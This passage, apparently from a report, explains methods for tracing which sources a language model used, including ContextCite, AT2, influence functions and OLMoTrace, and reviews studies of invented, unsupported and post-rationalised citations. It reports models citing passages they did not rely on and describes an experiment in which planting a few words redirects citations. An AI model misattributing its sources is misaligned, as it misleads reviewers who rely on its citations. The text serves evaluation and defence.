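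A change of 0.2 doesn't prove that the model ignored the passage. If the model can also get the fact from memory, removing the passage has little effect even if the model had used it. Abbas and colleagues therefore edit the passage instead of removing it. They replace a value, such as a date, with a false one everywhere it occurs in the retrieved passages and ask the question again. If the answer changes to the false value, the model was using the passages, and if it keeps the original value, the model was relying on memory. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, could give the right value without any passages for 220 of the statements they tested, but it gave the false value from the edited passages for 191 of them.

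The officer could try the same test by changing 80% to 70% in a copy of the policy and running the system again. The edit should be believable, because a model may use a passage and still not adopt an absurd value from it. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original in 4.6% of cases when the false dates were two to five years off, compared with 16.3% when they were at least 120 years off.

A model can produce the same text by reading a document in its prompt or by remembering it from training, so Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, look for traces of memory inside the model. They compare the model's internal numbers with and without a document in the prompt. On 250 Wikipedia passages, this separated older passages, which they assumed had been in the training data, from newer ones with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.95 across nine models. However, the "newer" passages dated from after February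 2018, and all nine models are recent enough to have trained on them. The method may therefore have detected the age of the text rather than memory of it. Yu, Xing and colleagues also stress that the method can't determine which source the model used for a particular answer.

### Citations that the model writes itself

The simplest way to get citations is to number the passages in the prompt and tell the model to add the right number after each statement. The model produces these numbers the same way it produces the rest of its text, by predicting the next token. The reviewer therefore has to check the citations along with the rest of the output, because they don't record which passages the model used.

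In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct decides whether to cite. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document. They then copied internal numbers from one run into the other and measured whether this made the model more likely to start a citation or end the sentence.

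Much of the decision to cite depended on matching names. Early layers marked "Uganda" in the question if the same name appeared in the document, and copying this mark could switch the citation on or off. The numbers at the answer's position were not among the most important. When the researchers made the components involved in citing 20% stronger, the model supplied more than 90% of the citations it had missed, and its answers barely changed. This suggests that the model answers and cites through partly separate processes.

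The irrelevant documents were about other places or people, so matching names was enough to tell them from the relevant ones. The experiment doesn't show whether the model would also cite a document about Uganda that lacks the answer. But it does explain how a model can attach a citation to an answer it reached without using the cited passage, which is called post-rationalisation. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) could sometimes move a citation to an unrelated passage by adding four words of the model's answer to that passage.

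### Citation functions from model providers

Model providers also offer citations as a built-in function. According to Anthropic's *Citations* page, the software splits PDFs and plain text into sentences. The company's model, Claude, then writes its answer with citations in a fixed format, and the software converts each citation into a quotation and a location, which is a page number for PDFs and a character range for plain text. A developer who wants different units, such as the clauses of a policy, can supply the text already divided.

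Anthropic states that the function never cites a document or location that the developer did not supply, which prevents one common error. The officer can rely on the quoted sentence being in the file. But the model still selects which sentence to cite, so the officer has to judge whether that sentence supports the statement.

The function can't cite images, so a bank statement that Alex scanned without readable text will never appear as a source. The model can see a document's title and any background notes that the developer adds, but it can't cite them. The function also doesn't guarantee a citation for every item, and a prompt that asks only for structured data may produce few or none. A correct statement may therefore lack a citation because of the file format or the prompt.

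Google offers a similar function for answers that draw on web searches. Each annotation marks a part of the answer and gives the web address of a source, but the reviewer has to find the relevant passage on the page. For other sources, such as a company's own document search, Google Cloud returns a list of retrieved passages and can add a second list that connects them to parts of the answer.

### Matching sentences to passages afterwards

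A provider can also add citations after the model has finished writing. The software splits the memo into statements and searches the documents for the passages most similar to each one, by shared words or by meaning. A second model then estimates how likely it is that the statement follows from the passage, a relation called entailment. If the estimate is high enough, the software links the statement to the passage.

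The entailment step matters because similarly worded passages can contradict each other. Suppose the policy reads "applications from customers who use more than 80% of their credit go to a senior officer". A search would rank this passage highly because it shares most of its words with the memo's sentence. But under the policy, a senior officer decides these applications, whereas according to the memo, the policy rules them out. A good entailment model should reject the match, and an officer who reads the policy paragraph will see the problem at once.

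*MegaMem* (2026), a system for searching very large collections of text, uses a separate module to pick out the supporting documents after the answer is final. This reduced the average number of documents listed from 5.00 to 2.31, so a reviewer has less to read. The count doesn't show whether the module kept the right ones.

Matching doesn't examine the model that produced the text, so it works on any text, even a memo written by a person, but it can't show what the model used. Abbas and colleagues tried four entailment models, and none could detect whether an answer came from memory or from the passages.

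### ContextCite: removing passages and fitting a line

Measuring a passage's influence requires changing the prompt. The obvious method is to remove one passage at a time, but, as with the lender's two warning signs, this misses overlapping evidence. Suppose that the lending policy and a staff handbook both state the 80% rule, and that the log-odds of the memo's sentence are 3.0 when the prompt contains either or both of them and −2.0 when it contains neither. Removing either one alone leaves the log-odds at 3.0, so both get a score of 0.

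ContextCite removes random combinations instead. It treats each sentence of the supplied documents as a source and works in three steps:

1. Choose a random set of sources to keep, with each one as likely to stay as to go. Run the model on the shortened prompt and compute the probability f(v) that it would write the original statement. Here v is a list with a 1 for each source that stays and a 0 for each one removed. Repeat this at least 32 times.
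2. Convert each probability into log-odds, g(v) = log[ f(v) / (1 − f(v)) ].
3. Find the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σ over v of [ g(v) − b − Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ ]² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

The weight wᵢ is the score of source i. The last term, a LASSO penalty, pushes most weights to zero. ContextCite needs few runs because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text with 98 sentences.

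This is close to what LIME does with the parts of an input. If all four combinations of the policy and the handbook appear equally often and there is no penalty, each source gets a weight of 2.5, half of the 5 points they provide together. The fitted line isn't exact, since it predicts log-odds of 4.25 instead of 3.0 when both sources are present, but it shows that both matter.

When ContextCite explains a single sentence, it keeps all the text the model wrote before that sentence fixed. If the memo's opening already mentions the 80% limit, the policy may therefore get a low score for the later sentence, so the officer should also check the scores for the opening.

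Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on news summaries and two sets of questions, using Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. Removing the sources ContextCite ranked highest lowered the probability of the original statement at least as much as removing those chosen by similarity, gradients or average attention. Average attention performed nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama but did poorly on Phi.

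ContextCite is most useful to a reviewer for finding a passage the model misread. Suppose Alex wrote "I missed one payment three years ago" and the memo reports three missed payments. Matching for support finds nothing, because no passage supports the claim. ContextCite should point to Alex's sentence, so the officer can see what went wrong. The method can also reveal tampering. In tests with instructions to the model hidden in a document, ContextCite ranked the hidden text first more than 95% of the time.

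A low score doesn't show that the model didn't use a passage, although a high score is good evidence that the passage mattered. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect ContextCite to attribute a statement to no part of the prompt if the model answers from memory. Abbas and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, using their false values to establish which answers came from memory. ContextCite's scores separated those answers from the rest with an AUC of 0.507, which is no better than guessing. The test had only 35 answers from memory, but the result fits the example of the annual percentage rate, in which removing the passage has little effect whether or not the model used it.

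The extra runs also add time and expense for every statement. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up the one-at-a-time method, for example by substituting a smaller model, but smaller models match the real model's scores less closely.

### AT2: predicting influence from attention

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoid repeated runs by predicting their results from attention weights. Averaging all the heads treats an attention sink and a head that copies figures as equally informative. Their method, AT2, instead learns a coefficient θ for each head:

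scoreᵢ = Σ over layers l and heads h of θₗₕ × Aₗₕ(i)

Aₗₕ(i) is the total attention that head h in layer l gives to the tokens of source i, averaged over the tokens of the statement.

Suppose one attention head gives 0.9 of its attention to the greeting in Alex's letter and 0.1 to the policy, while a second gives 0.2 to the greeting and 0.7 to the policy. On average, the greeting gets 0.55 and the policy 0.40, so the greeting looks more important. If AT2 has learned a coefficient of 0 for the first head and 10 for the second, the greeting scores 2 and the policy 7.

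The coefficients come from experiments like ContextCite's. For each of 2,000 training examples, the researchers blocked random parts of the prompt 32 times and recorded how the probability of the answer changed. They then chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted these changes. This takes about 64,000 runs, but a provider only has to do it once per model. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run.

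In tests on three models, AT2 predicted the effects of removing passages about as well as methods that repeat the removals for each answer. Coefficients learned from general examples worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself. AT2 can also trace an answer to the reasoning a model writes before it, which would help if a memo's recommendation depended on a mistake in that reasoning.

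AT2 gives a better reason to trust attention than a letter shaded by attention weights, because it compares the weights with what happens when parts of the prompt are removed. But because AT2 learns from these removals, it can miss a passage that states a fact the model learned in training, since removing that passage may not change the output.

### Influence functions

A sentence that owes little to the prompt must owe more to training. The ideal test of a training example's effect would be to train the model again without it and see what changes. Nobody can afford to do that for each of billions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result from the gradients of the model's error, or loss L:

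influence(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example and z′ is the output in question. Each gradient ∇L describes how a small change in the model's weights would change the loss on that text. If the two gradients point the same way, a small change that lowers the loss on z also lowers it on z′. The matrix H, called the Hessian, measures how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Dividing by H gives more importance to directions with little curvature, where the weights can change without raising the average loss much.

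The curvature correction can reverse the ranking of documents. Suppose a model has two weights and the gradients are (1, 2) for the output, (2, 0) for document A and (−1, 1) for document B. Without the correction, A scores 2 and B scores 1. If the loss has a curvature of 4 along the first weight and 0.5 along the second, the corrected scores are 0.5 for A and 3.75 for B.

A large model has billions of weights, so software can only approximate H. The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which neural networks seldom reach. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the method finds relevant documents anyway. They trained small GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that mention both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. They kept only the facts that a model learned with those sentences but not without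 them, then counted how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both halves.

At best, 35% of the top sentences mentioned both halves of the fact in a general collection of texts, and 26% did in Wikipedia. With one of the three approximations, about two-thirds of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one half, such as Paris without France. These sentences may still have affected the output, since a model trained on many sentences about Paris becomes more likely to write "Paris". But a reviewer who opens them will usually find no evidence for the fact. Results were better for grammar, where up to 86% of the top sentences contained the relevant construction.

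The list of training documents also depends on the attribution method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models. Methods agreed moderately on how to rank the training documents when they used the same kind of information, such as gradients or shared words, but agreed little when they used different kinds.

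Researchers often judge such methods by fact tracing, which *TRAK* (2023) describes as finding the training examples that cause a model to state a fact. In the benchmark *TRAK* uses, a method succeeds if it retrieves texts that express the fact. This assumes that the model learned the fact from those texts, which the results of Sindlinger and colleagues call into question. Retraining is a more direct check, but it takes a lot of computing. It took about 5,700 hours on graphics processors for *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar.

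### OLMoTrace: exact matches in the training data

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, take a much simpler approach, which is to search the training data for the model's exact words. Their tool works with OLMo, a family of language models whose training data are public. The data for the largest model in the study contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The search has five steps:

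1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data, without crossing the end of a sentence.
2. Keep the most distinctive ones. The tool multiplies together how common each token is, so long stretches with rare words rank first. It keeps about one stretch for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches and duplicate documents.
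5. Rank the documents by how many important words they share with the question and the whole answer, and colour them accordingly.

A sorted index of the training data makes this fast. For answers of about 458 tokens, the search took 4.5 seconds on average.

An exact match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the model learned them from that document. The model might have learned the same fact from many paraphrases that the search would not find. The document may also not support the statement, since a page that debunks a claim often repeats it word for word. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matches as causes, supporting evidence or citations.

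Small changes can also hide a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. It found that each new name interrupted the match, so in longer pieces of code the true source no longer ranked first.

OLMoTrace can still help with fact-checking. When OLMo wrote that Seattle's Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool found the phrase in web pages, and the user could open the originals and judge how reliable they were. It would help less with Alex's memo, because the lender's internal policy and Alex's letter were presumably never in the training data.

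### Who can use each technique

| Technique | What it can show | What it needs | Who usually has this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations by the model | Where to look for support | Documents in the prompt | Provider or deployer |
| Matching afterwards | Probable support | The output and the documents | Anyone who holds both |
| Editing a value | Whether the output follows the passage | Permission to change the prompt and rerun | Provider, deployer, sometimes the reviewer |
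| ContextCite | Which passages changed the output's probability | Many runs and the probability of a given text | Whoever runs an open-weight model |
| AT2 | A fast estimate of the same | Attention weights and one round of training | Whoever runs an open-weight model |
| Influence functions | An estimate of training influence | Weights, gradients and training data | The model's developer |
| OLMoTrace | Word-for-word overlap | The full training data | The developer, or anyone if the data are public |

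The developer of a closed model could run any of these methods, but its customers usually can't. Abbas and colleagues note that their comparison with and without the passages requires probabilities that leading closed models don't provide. Customers can still use the text-only, observational method of Rezaee and colleagues. A lender that buys access to a closed model can therefore check whether sources support an output and edit input values, but it has to ask the developer about training data.

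### Checking a claim outside the model

A link to a bank statement lets the officer look up Alex's payments, compare them with the lender's own records and ask Alex about any that don't match. A heatmap of Alex's letter doesn't show whether Alex is in arrears, even if the word "arrears" is dark.

The officer can also check who wrote the source, when they wrote it, and whether it applies to this customer. Suppose the lender raised its limit from 80% to 90% last month, but the search component still retrieves the old policy. The memo's sentence follows from the cited paragraph, and ContextCite correctly finds that the paragraph influenced it, but the refusal is based on an outdated rule. The officer can discover this by comparing the cited paragraph with the current policy.

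## When does a citation mislead a reviewer?

A citation in Alex's memo can fail in four ways. The source may not exist. It may exist but not support the sentence. It may support the sentence but be a poor authority on the subject. Or it may be a good source that the model didn't use. A reviewer can find a dead link by clicking on it, but can't tell whether the model used a page by reading it.

### The source does not exist

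A language model that writes references from memory combines names, titles and journals that often occur together. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models invent references. They asked 13 models for lists of references in 40 areas of computer science, extracted about 332,000 references from the replies and searched for each title in databases and on the web. They counted a reference as invented if no title matched closely. A manual check of 400 references counted as invented confirmed that 98% of them were.

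The share of invented references ranged from 14% for DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. It was 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, 51% for GPT-5 and 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Allowing the models to search the web made no consistent difference. All 13 models date from September 2025 or earlier. Xu and colleagues warn that these percentages are not real-world rates, because researchers normally look for references while writing a particular argument. They also found at least one invalid reference in 1.07% of 56,381 papers from eight computer-science conferences. That share rose to 1.61% in 2025.

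Products that search the web invent fewer sources, but they still invent some. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the web addresses cited by ten commercial models and research agents. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the addresses did not work, and 3% to 13% had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, and had probably never existed.

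A dead link doesn't prove that the model invented the source. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer that cited the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment at an address that had gone offline months earlier. The source was real and excellent, but the reader could no longer check it.

Providers can largely solve this problem. When Rao and colleagues gave models a tool for testing links, the share of dead links fell below 1%. A system that can cite only the documents in its prompt, like the one behind Alex's memo, can rule out invented sources. Asking a language model whether a reference is real works much less well, so it is safer to look up the title. In the *GHOSTCITE* study, 13 models with web search judged 100 references from published papers, half of them invalid, and were right only 38% of the time on average.

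### The source exists but does not support the statement

Seo and colleagues built the CiteTrace data set, the largest recent measurement of unsupported citations. In March and April 2026, they put 11,200 questions from 28 online communities to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. The questions covered subjects such as medicine, law and personal finance. The researchers then downloaded the cited pages and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, rate how well each page supported the sentence that cited it. On a sample, GPT-4o-mini's ratings agreed well with human ratings.

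Of 761,495 citations, 30.6% failed this check. The rate was 12.3% for Claude Haiku, 42.3% for GPT-5 and 44.9% for the worst model. In most failures (24.5% of all citations), the judge found that the page did not contain the claim at all. Some of these may be measurement errors, since a downloaded page can lack a table or section that a person would see in a browser.

Even when the failure rate is low, a long answer can easily contain a failed citation. About 13% of Claude Sonnet's citations failed, but its answers had nearly 13 citations each, and 63% of the answers contained at least one failure. An officer who checks one citation in a memo and finds it correct has learned little about the others.

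Research reports that models write after many searches have the same weakness. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and found that more than 94% of links from the strongest models worked and more than 80% led to relevant pages. But only 39% to 77% of the cited statements were accurate when compared with the source. A reviewer who only checks that the linked page is about the right subject will miss most of these errors.

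Citations can distort a source in subtle ways. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, sorted these distortions into nine categories, including changed numbers, reversed findings, and claims that are broader or narrower than the source allows. One of their real examples is a study that counted how many focus groups other researchers had used. The study's team later examined 205 articles that cited it and found that about half had presented such descriptive figures as recommendations, which the study had not made.

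The VeriCite data set pairs 1,453 citations with the relevant passages. Annotators created the incorrect citations by distorting correct ones, so the mix of errors doesn't show how common each type is in practice. With reasoning switched on, eight models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 92% to 97% at separating correct citations from incorrect ones, but only 47% to 60% at identifying the type of error. (Both scores are macro-F1, which gives each category equal weight.) While reasoning, the models sometimes corrected a wrong name before they judged the citation, and so overlooked the error.

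These results are far better than the 38% in the *GHOSTCITE* study, probably in part because the models were given the right passage. If the software can find the relevant passage, a provider could use a model to warn the officer about doubtful citations, but the officer would still have to work out what is wrong.

Human authors also misquote their sources. Liu and colleagues cite a review of medical journals that found a total error rate of 25.4%, with about half of the errors classed as major. The total rate is close to the average in CiteTrace, although the two studies define errors differently.

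### The source supports the statement but is unsuitable

Seo and colleagues also rated whether each type of source suited the subject. A personal blog might be good enough for a question about cooking but not for one about medicine. By this standard, 27.1% of citations came from unsuitable sources. The rate was 38.3% on subjects such as health, law and money, where mistakes can do serious harm, and 21.1% on other subjects. Of all citations, 29% were to blogs and social media, 21% to company pages, 18% to official institutions and 9% to research.

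A reviewer can't tell this from the answer alone. When the researchers asked about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and every citation matched its source. Google's and Perplexity's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of their citations failed the support check.

No model did well on both support and suitability. GPT-5 had the best sources, with 8.0% unsuitable, but often misreported them. Claude Haiku reported its sources most accurately, but 30.1% of them were unsuitable. The study's breakdown implies that about half of all citations failed at least one of the two checks, and that suitable sources failed the support check more often than unsuitable ones (about 33% compared with 24%). A reviewer therefore still has reason to read the cited page when it is on a government website.

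Choosing a larger model from the same provider made little difference to how suitable the sources were. Seo and colleagues attribute 96% of the variation in suitability to differences between providers. They suspect the search systems are the cause, but could not test those separately. Reasoning can reduce unsupported citations. One of Perplexity's reasoning models had 18.0%, compared with 34.1% for its non-reasoning counterpart, but the two models' sources were about equally suitable.

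Seo and colleagues could download the sources for only 63% of the citations, and the missing pages were mostly forums and blogs, so they call their failure rates lower bounds. This is reasonable for suitability, but the missing pages could shift the support rate either way. Their suitability score is rather crude because it rates the type of source and not the page itself, so a specialist's careful blog post on a medical question fails and an official page that is ten years out of date passes.

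### The source supports the statement but the model did not use it

A source can pass all these checks without having influenced the sentence. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the source was among the documents the model received, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

In the most direct measurement so far, Abbas and colleagues put false values into the retrieved passages and tested Llama-3.1-8B and five sizes of Qwen2.5. In 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases they could classify, the model kept the original value, which suggests it was answering from memory. For example, after they changed the relevant date in every passage to 1866, Qwen2.5-7B still wrote that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037 and cited two of the passages.

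The presence of a citation did not help identify these answers. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the statements from memory had a citation, about the same share as for statements that followed the passages. Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect statements from memory using the models' probabilities, but at best 45% of the statements their detector flagged came from memory. They conclude that the detector is not accurate enough to use.

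The measured rates depend heavily on the details of the test. At first, the researchers forgot to change the value in the passages' titles, and the rate for Qwen2.5-7B came out at 18.7% instead of 8.2%. Some models also flagged the edits. About a quarter of Qwen2.5-14B's answers gave the false value but added that the source seemed to be wrong, which is what a reviewer would want. The test works only for statements that contain a number. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so the rates for today's leading models are unknown.

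### The planting experiment

Wallat and colleagues had earlier taken the opposite approach, changing which passages look like good sources. They used Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. After the model answered a question from five passages, they took a short statement from the answer, usually two to four tokens long, and added it to a different document. They then ran the model again and checked whether it cited that document for the statement.

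When the added words were in a document from outside the original results, the model cited that document in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else. These rates cover only the cases in which the original statement reappeared in the new answer, 63% to 70% of the total. Wallat and colleagues took these citations as a sign of post-rationalisation.

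Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and stricter rules, which required each sentence of the answer to end with exactly one citation. They took the four consecutive words with the most letters from a sentence, added them to the end of a passage that the model had not cited for that sentence, and ran the model again. The original source stayed in the prompt. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the cartoon.

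They also added a control that the original experiment lacked. To find out how many citations moved because of the planted words, one has to subtract the rate at which the model cites the same passage without them:

effect = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

In the main version of the experiment, the second term is zero by design. Removing the four words restores the original prompt, and the model's settings make it give the same answer to that prompt every time. The researchers had chosen a passage that this answer did not cite for the sentence. In another version, they replaced an uncited passage with one from a different question. The model might cite the new passage even without planted words, but this happened in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

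The control matters most for passages that the answer already cites for another sentence. If any citation of the passage counts, the rate without planting is 100%, because the researchers selected passages that the model had already cited. The rate after planting, 79% to 90%, would look alarming without this comparison.

The table gives the main version's results for Qwen2.5-7B and three search agents that other developers trained from it. The questions in the first three rows come with passages from Wikipedia, and those in the last row come with passages from other web pages.

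| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The developers had trained the three agents with reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers. None of the agents was significantly better than the original model at keeping its citations in place, and R-Search was significantly worse on RAGTruth. This is unsurprising, because the reward did not depend on the citations.

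The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, which on Natural Questions would mean halving the rate, so it may have missed a smaller improvement from the training. Khan and Bhuyan also gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search as they do in normal use.

### Is one citation in seven unfaithful?

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. This is slightly too high, because 145 of 1,123 citations moved across the three Wikipedia data sets, or about one in eight. On the other web pages, about one in 35 moved. A bigger problem is that the experiment measures how often a citation moves after someone edits a passage, not how often citations are unfaithful when the passages are unedited.

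Suppose the model reads the lending policy, writes the sentence about the 80% limit, then chooses a citation by looking for similar words and cites the policy. If someone adds four words from the sentence to Alex's letter, the model may cite the letter instead. The experiment would count this as post-rationalisation, but the original citation named the document the model had used.

The experiment can also miss unfaithful citations. A model may answer from memory and cite an encyclopedia article because its wording resembles the answer. If the four planted words are too few to make another passage look more similar, the citation stays in place and the experiment doesn't count it as unfaithful, even though the model never used the article. The true rate of unfaithful citations could therefore be higher or lower than one in seven.

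Even the moved citations are open to interpretation. After planting, the passage contains some of the answer's words, and the prompt told the model to answer only from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model could be following that instruction when it cites the edited passage, and they did not check a sample by hand. This defence of the citation is weak in the Joker example, because the four planted words, "Heath Ledger plays the", don't say whom he plays. It would be stronger if they contained the whole fact.

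One in seven is within the 4.6% to 16.3% range that Abbas and colleagues found for the same model with their false dates. But the two experiments measure different things, so the similarity doesn't confirm either result.

The planting experiment does show that similar wording can attract a citation even when a better source is available. This could happen without tampering if a retrieved document repeats phrases from the answer in another context. Someone who wants the model to cite a particular document could also add phrases to it that are likely to appear in the answer. In both cases, an officer who checks the cited passage for the whole claim, and not just for familiar words, can see that it doesn't support the sentence.

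### Inside one model's decision to cite

A possible explanation for the planting results is the name matching that van Dort and Heuss found in Llama-3.1-8B. They measured the model's inclination to cite as the logit of an opening bracket minus the logit of a full stop. After copying part of the model's internal numbers from the run with a relevant document into the run with an irrelevant one, they computed

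score = (inclination after copying − inclination in the irrelevant run) / (inclination in the relevant run − inclination in the irrelevant run)

If the inclination is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and 1 after copying, the score is 3/6, so the copied part restores half of the difference.

No single part of the model controlled the decision to cite. Copying the output of one attention head usually restored only 10% to 30% of the difference, but disrupting certain heads removed more than 60% of it. Van Dort and Heuss infer that several conditions must hold before the model cites. When the parts that mattered most were weakened by 40%, 9 of 13 unwanted citations disappeared.

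They then strengthened the same parts while the model answered 6,808 questions that each required several documents. The share of answers that cited exactly the right documents rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. These parts seem to have much more effect on whether the model cites at all than on which documents it cites, although the strict scoring also missed some citations in an unusual format.

The study covers one small model, and its main experiments used a single document and questions with the same sentence structure. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they could not determine how far answering and citing rely on the same parts of the model. Matching names would fit the Joker example, where the planted words included Heath Ledger's name, but nobody has shown that Qwen2.5-7B works in the same way.

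### When support is enough

The officer may need only a reliable supporting source to check whether a statement in the memo is true. Wallat and colleagues object that legal and medical documents can be too complicated for a simple check, so readers also need to know that the model relied on them. But a model can rely on a document and misunderstand it, so a reviewer who understands the document is still needed.

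Support from one source can mislead when the sources disagree. Suppose the search finds both the policy with the 80% limit and a later circular that raises the limit to 90%. A model that learned the 80% figure in training may cite the policy and ignore the circular. An officer who opens only the cited passage will find that it supports the answer. For important statements, the display should therefore also let the officer open the passages that the model retrieved but did not cite.

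Other review tasks do require knowing what the model used:

- When the lender changes its policy, someone has to check that the memos change too. A model that relies on memory may continue to apply the old limit while citing the new policy.
- When a memo contains an error, the remedy depends on where the error came from. Correcting a document won't help if the model never used it.
- If Alex's file contains a medical letter that the lender must not take into account, the absence of a citation doesn't show that the model ignored it. The officer can run the system again without the letter and compare the recommendations.
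- If Alex asks which documents led to the refusal, the list of citations is not a reliable answer. It shows where the officer can find support for the memo's statements, but the recommendation may have depended on something else in the file.

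## Do these explanations help reviewers catch errors?

On average, people who see an AI system's answer with an explanation make only slightly better decisions than people who see the answer alone. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 experiments in which people classified cases with or without help from AI. People given AI advice with an explanation scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people given no advice, but only 0.09 higher than people given advice without an explanation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an explanation does better than about 70% of those who worked alone, and better than about 54% of those who saw only the AI's answer.

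Even 0.09 may be too high, because the effect was smaller in experiments with a lower risk of bias. Haag rated this risk by asking, for example, whether the researchers had assigned people to groups at random and whether they had dropped participants afterwards. Explanations added 0.28 standard deviations in the experiments at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those at low risk. The 0.05 was not statistically significant.

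The type of explanation made no reliable difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for examples of similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but gaps of this size could easily be due to chance. Haag suggests that an explanation helps when it presents information in the form the task requires, an idea known as cognitive fit. This would explain why the same type of chart helps in one experiment and not in another, although the analysis did not measure fit.

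These averages also combine decisions where the AI was right with decisions where it was wrong, so they don't show whether reviewers catch more errors. If the AI is usually right, a display that simply makes people accept more outputs will raise their overall accuracy but also make them miss more errors. This effect can be seen only in experiments that report results separately for right and wrong outputs.

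### What people do with a bar chart

Feature attribution may add so little partly because of how people read it. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 335 people to predict an AI system's output from five attributes of, for example, a wine. One group saw signed bars, which show whether each attribute counted for or against an outcome, another saw unsigned importance scores, and a third saw no explanation.

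People shown signed bars added them up, at least roughly, while people shown unsigned scores were less consistent. Depending on the data set, 22% to 35% of the unsigned group's test sessions best matched a strategy that ignored the explanation, and a few people treated the importance scores as if they were the attributes themselves. Bin Rawshan and colleagues identified these strategies by having 20 students think aloud, then inferred from the larger group's answers which strategies its members used. Another 165 recruits failed the comprehension questions and did not take part, so the results exclude people who can't read such charts.

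Adding up the bars is a good way to predict the AI's output, but the bars add up to that output whether it is right or wrong. An officer who finds that Alex's chart adds up to 44 has checked only the chart's arithmetic, though it may feel like confirmation. To find an error, the officer would have to notice that a bar is unreasonable or that an important fact has no bar.

### Heatmaps and doctors' diagnoses

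In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps protect doctors from a bad model. In this trial, 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions came from a standard model and others from deliberately biased models, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. The researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to see the predictions with or without heatmaps.

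Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them. Heatmaps prevented about a fifth of the loss at best, and that difference was small enough to be chance. This is disappointing for anyone who hopes heatmaps will expose shortcuts, because the biased models relied on the kind of cue that a doctor should reject.

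A smaller study found little benefit from heatmaps even without a deliberate bias. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations. In the study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The 0.8-point gain with the heatmap was not statistically significant, and some of it may have come from seeing the scans again, because the heatmap came last.

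The review classes 23 of 34 studies that measured clinicians' decisions as positive. It includes the neurosurgeon study because of the rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, although nearly all of that rise came from the prediction. The tally therefore shows how often doctors did better with an explained AI system, not how often the explanation caused the improvement. Most of the studies were also small, with ten clinicians or fewer in 33 of the 51.

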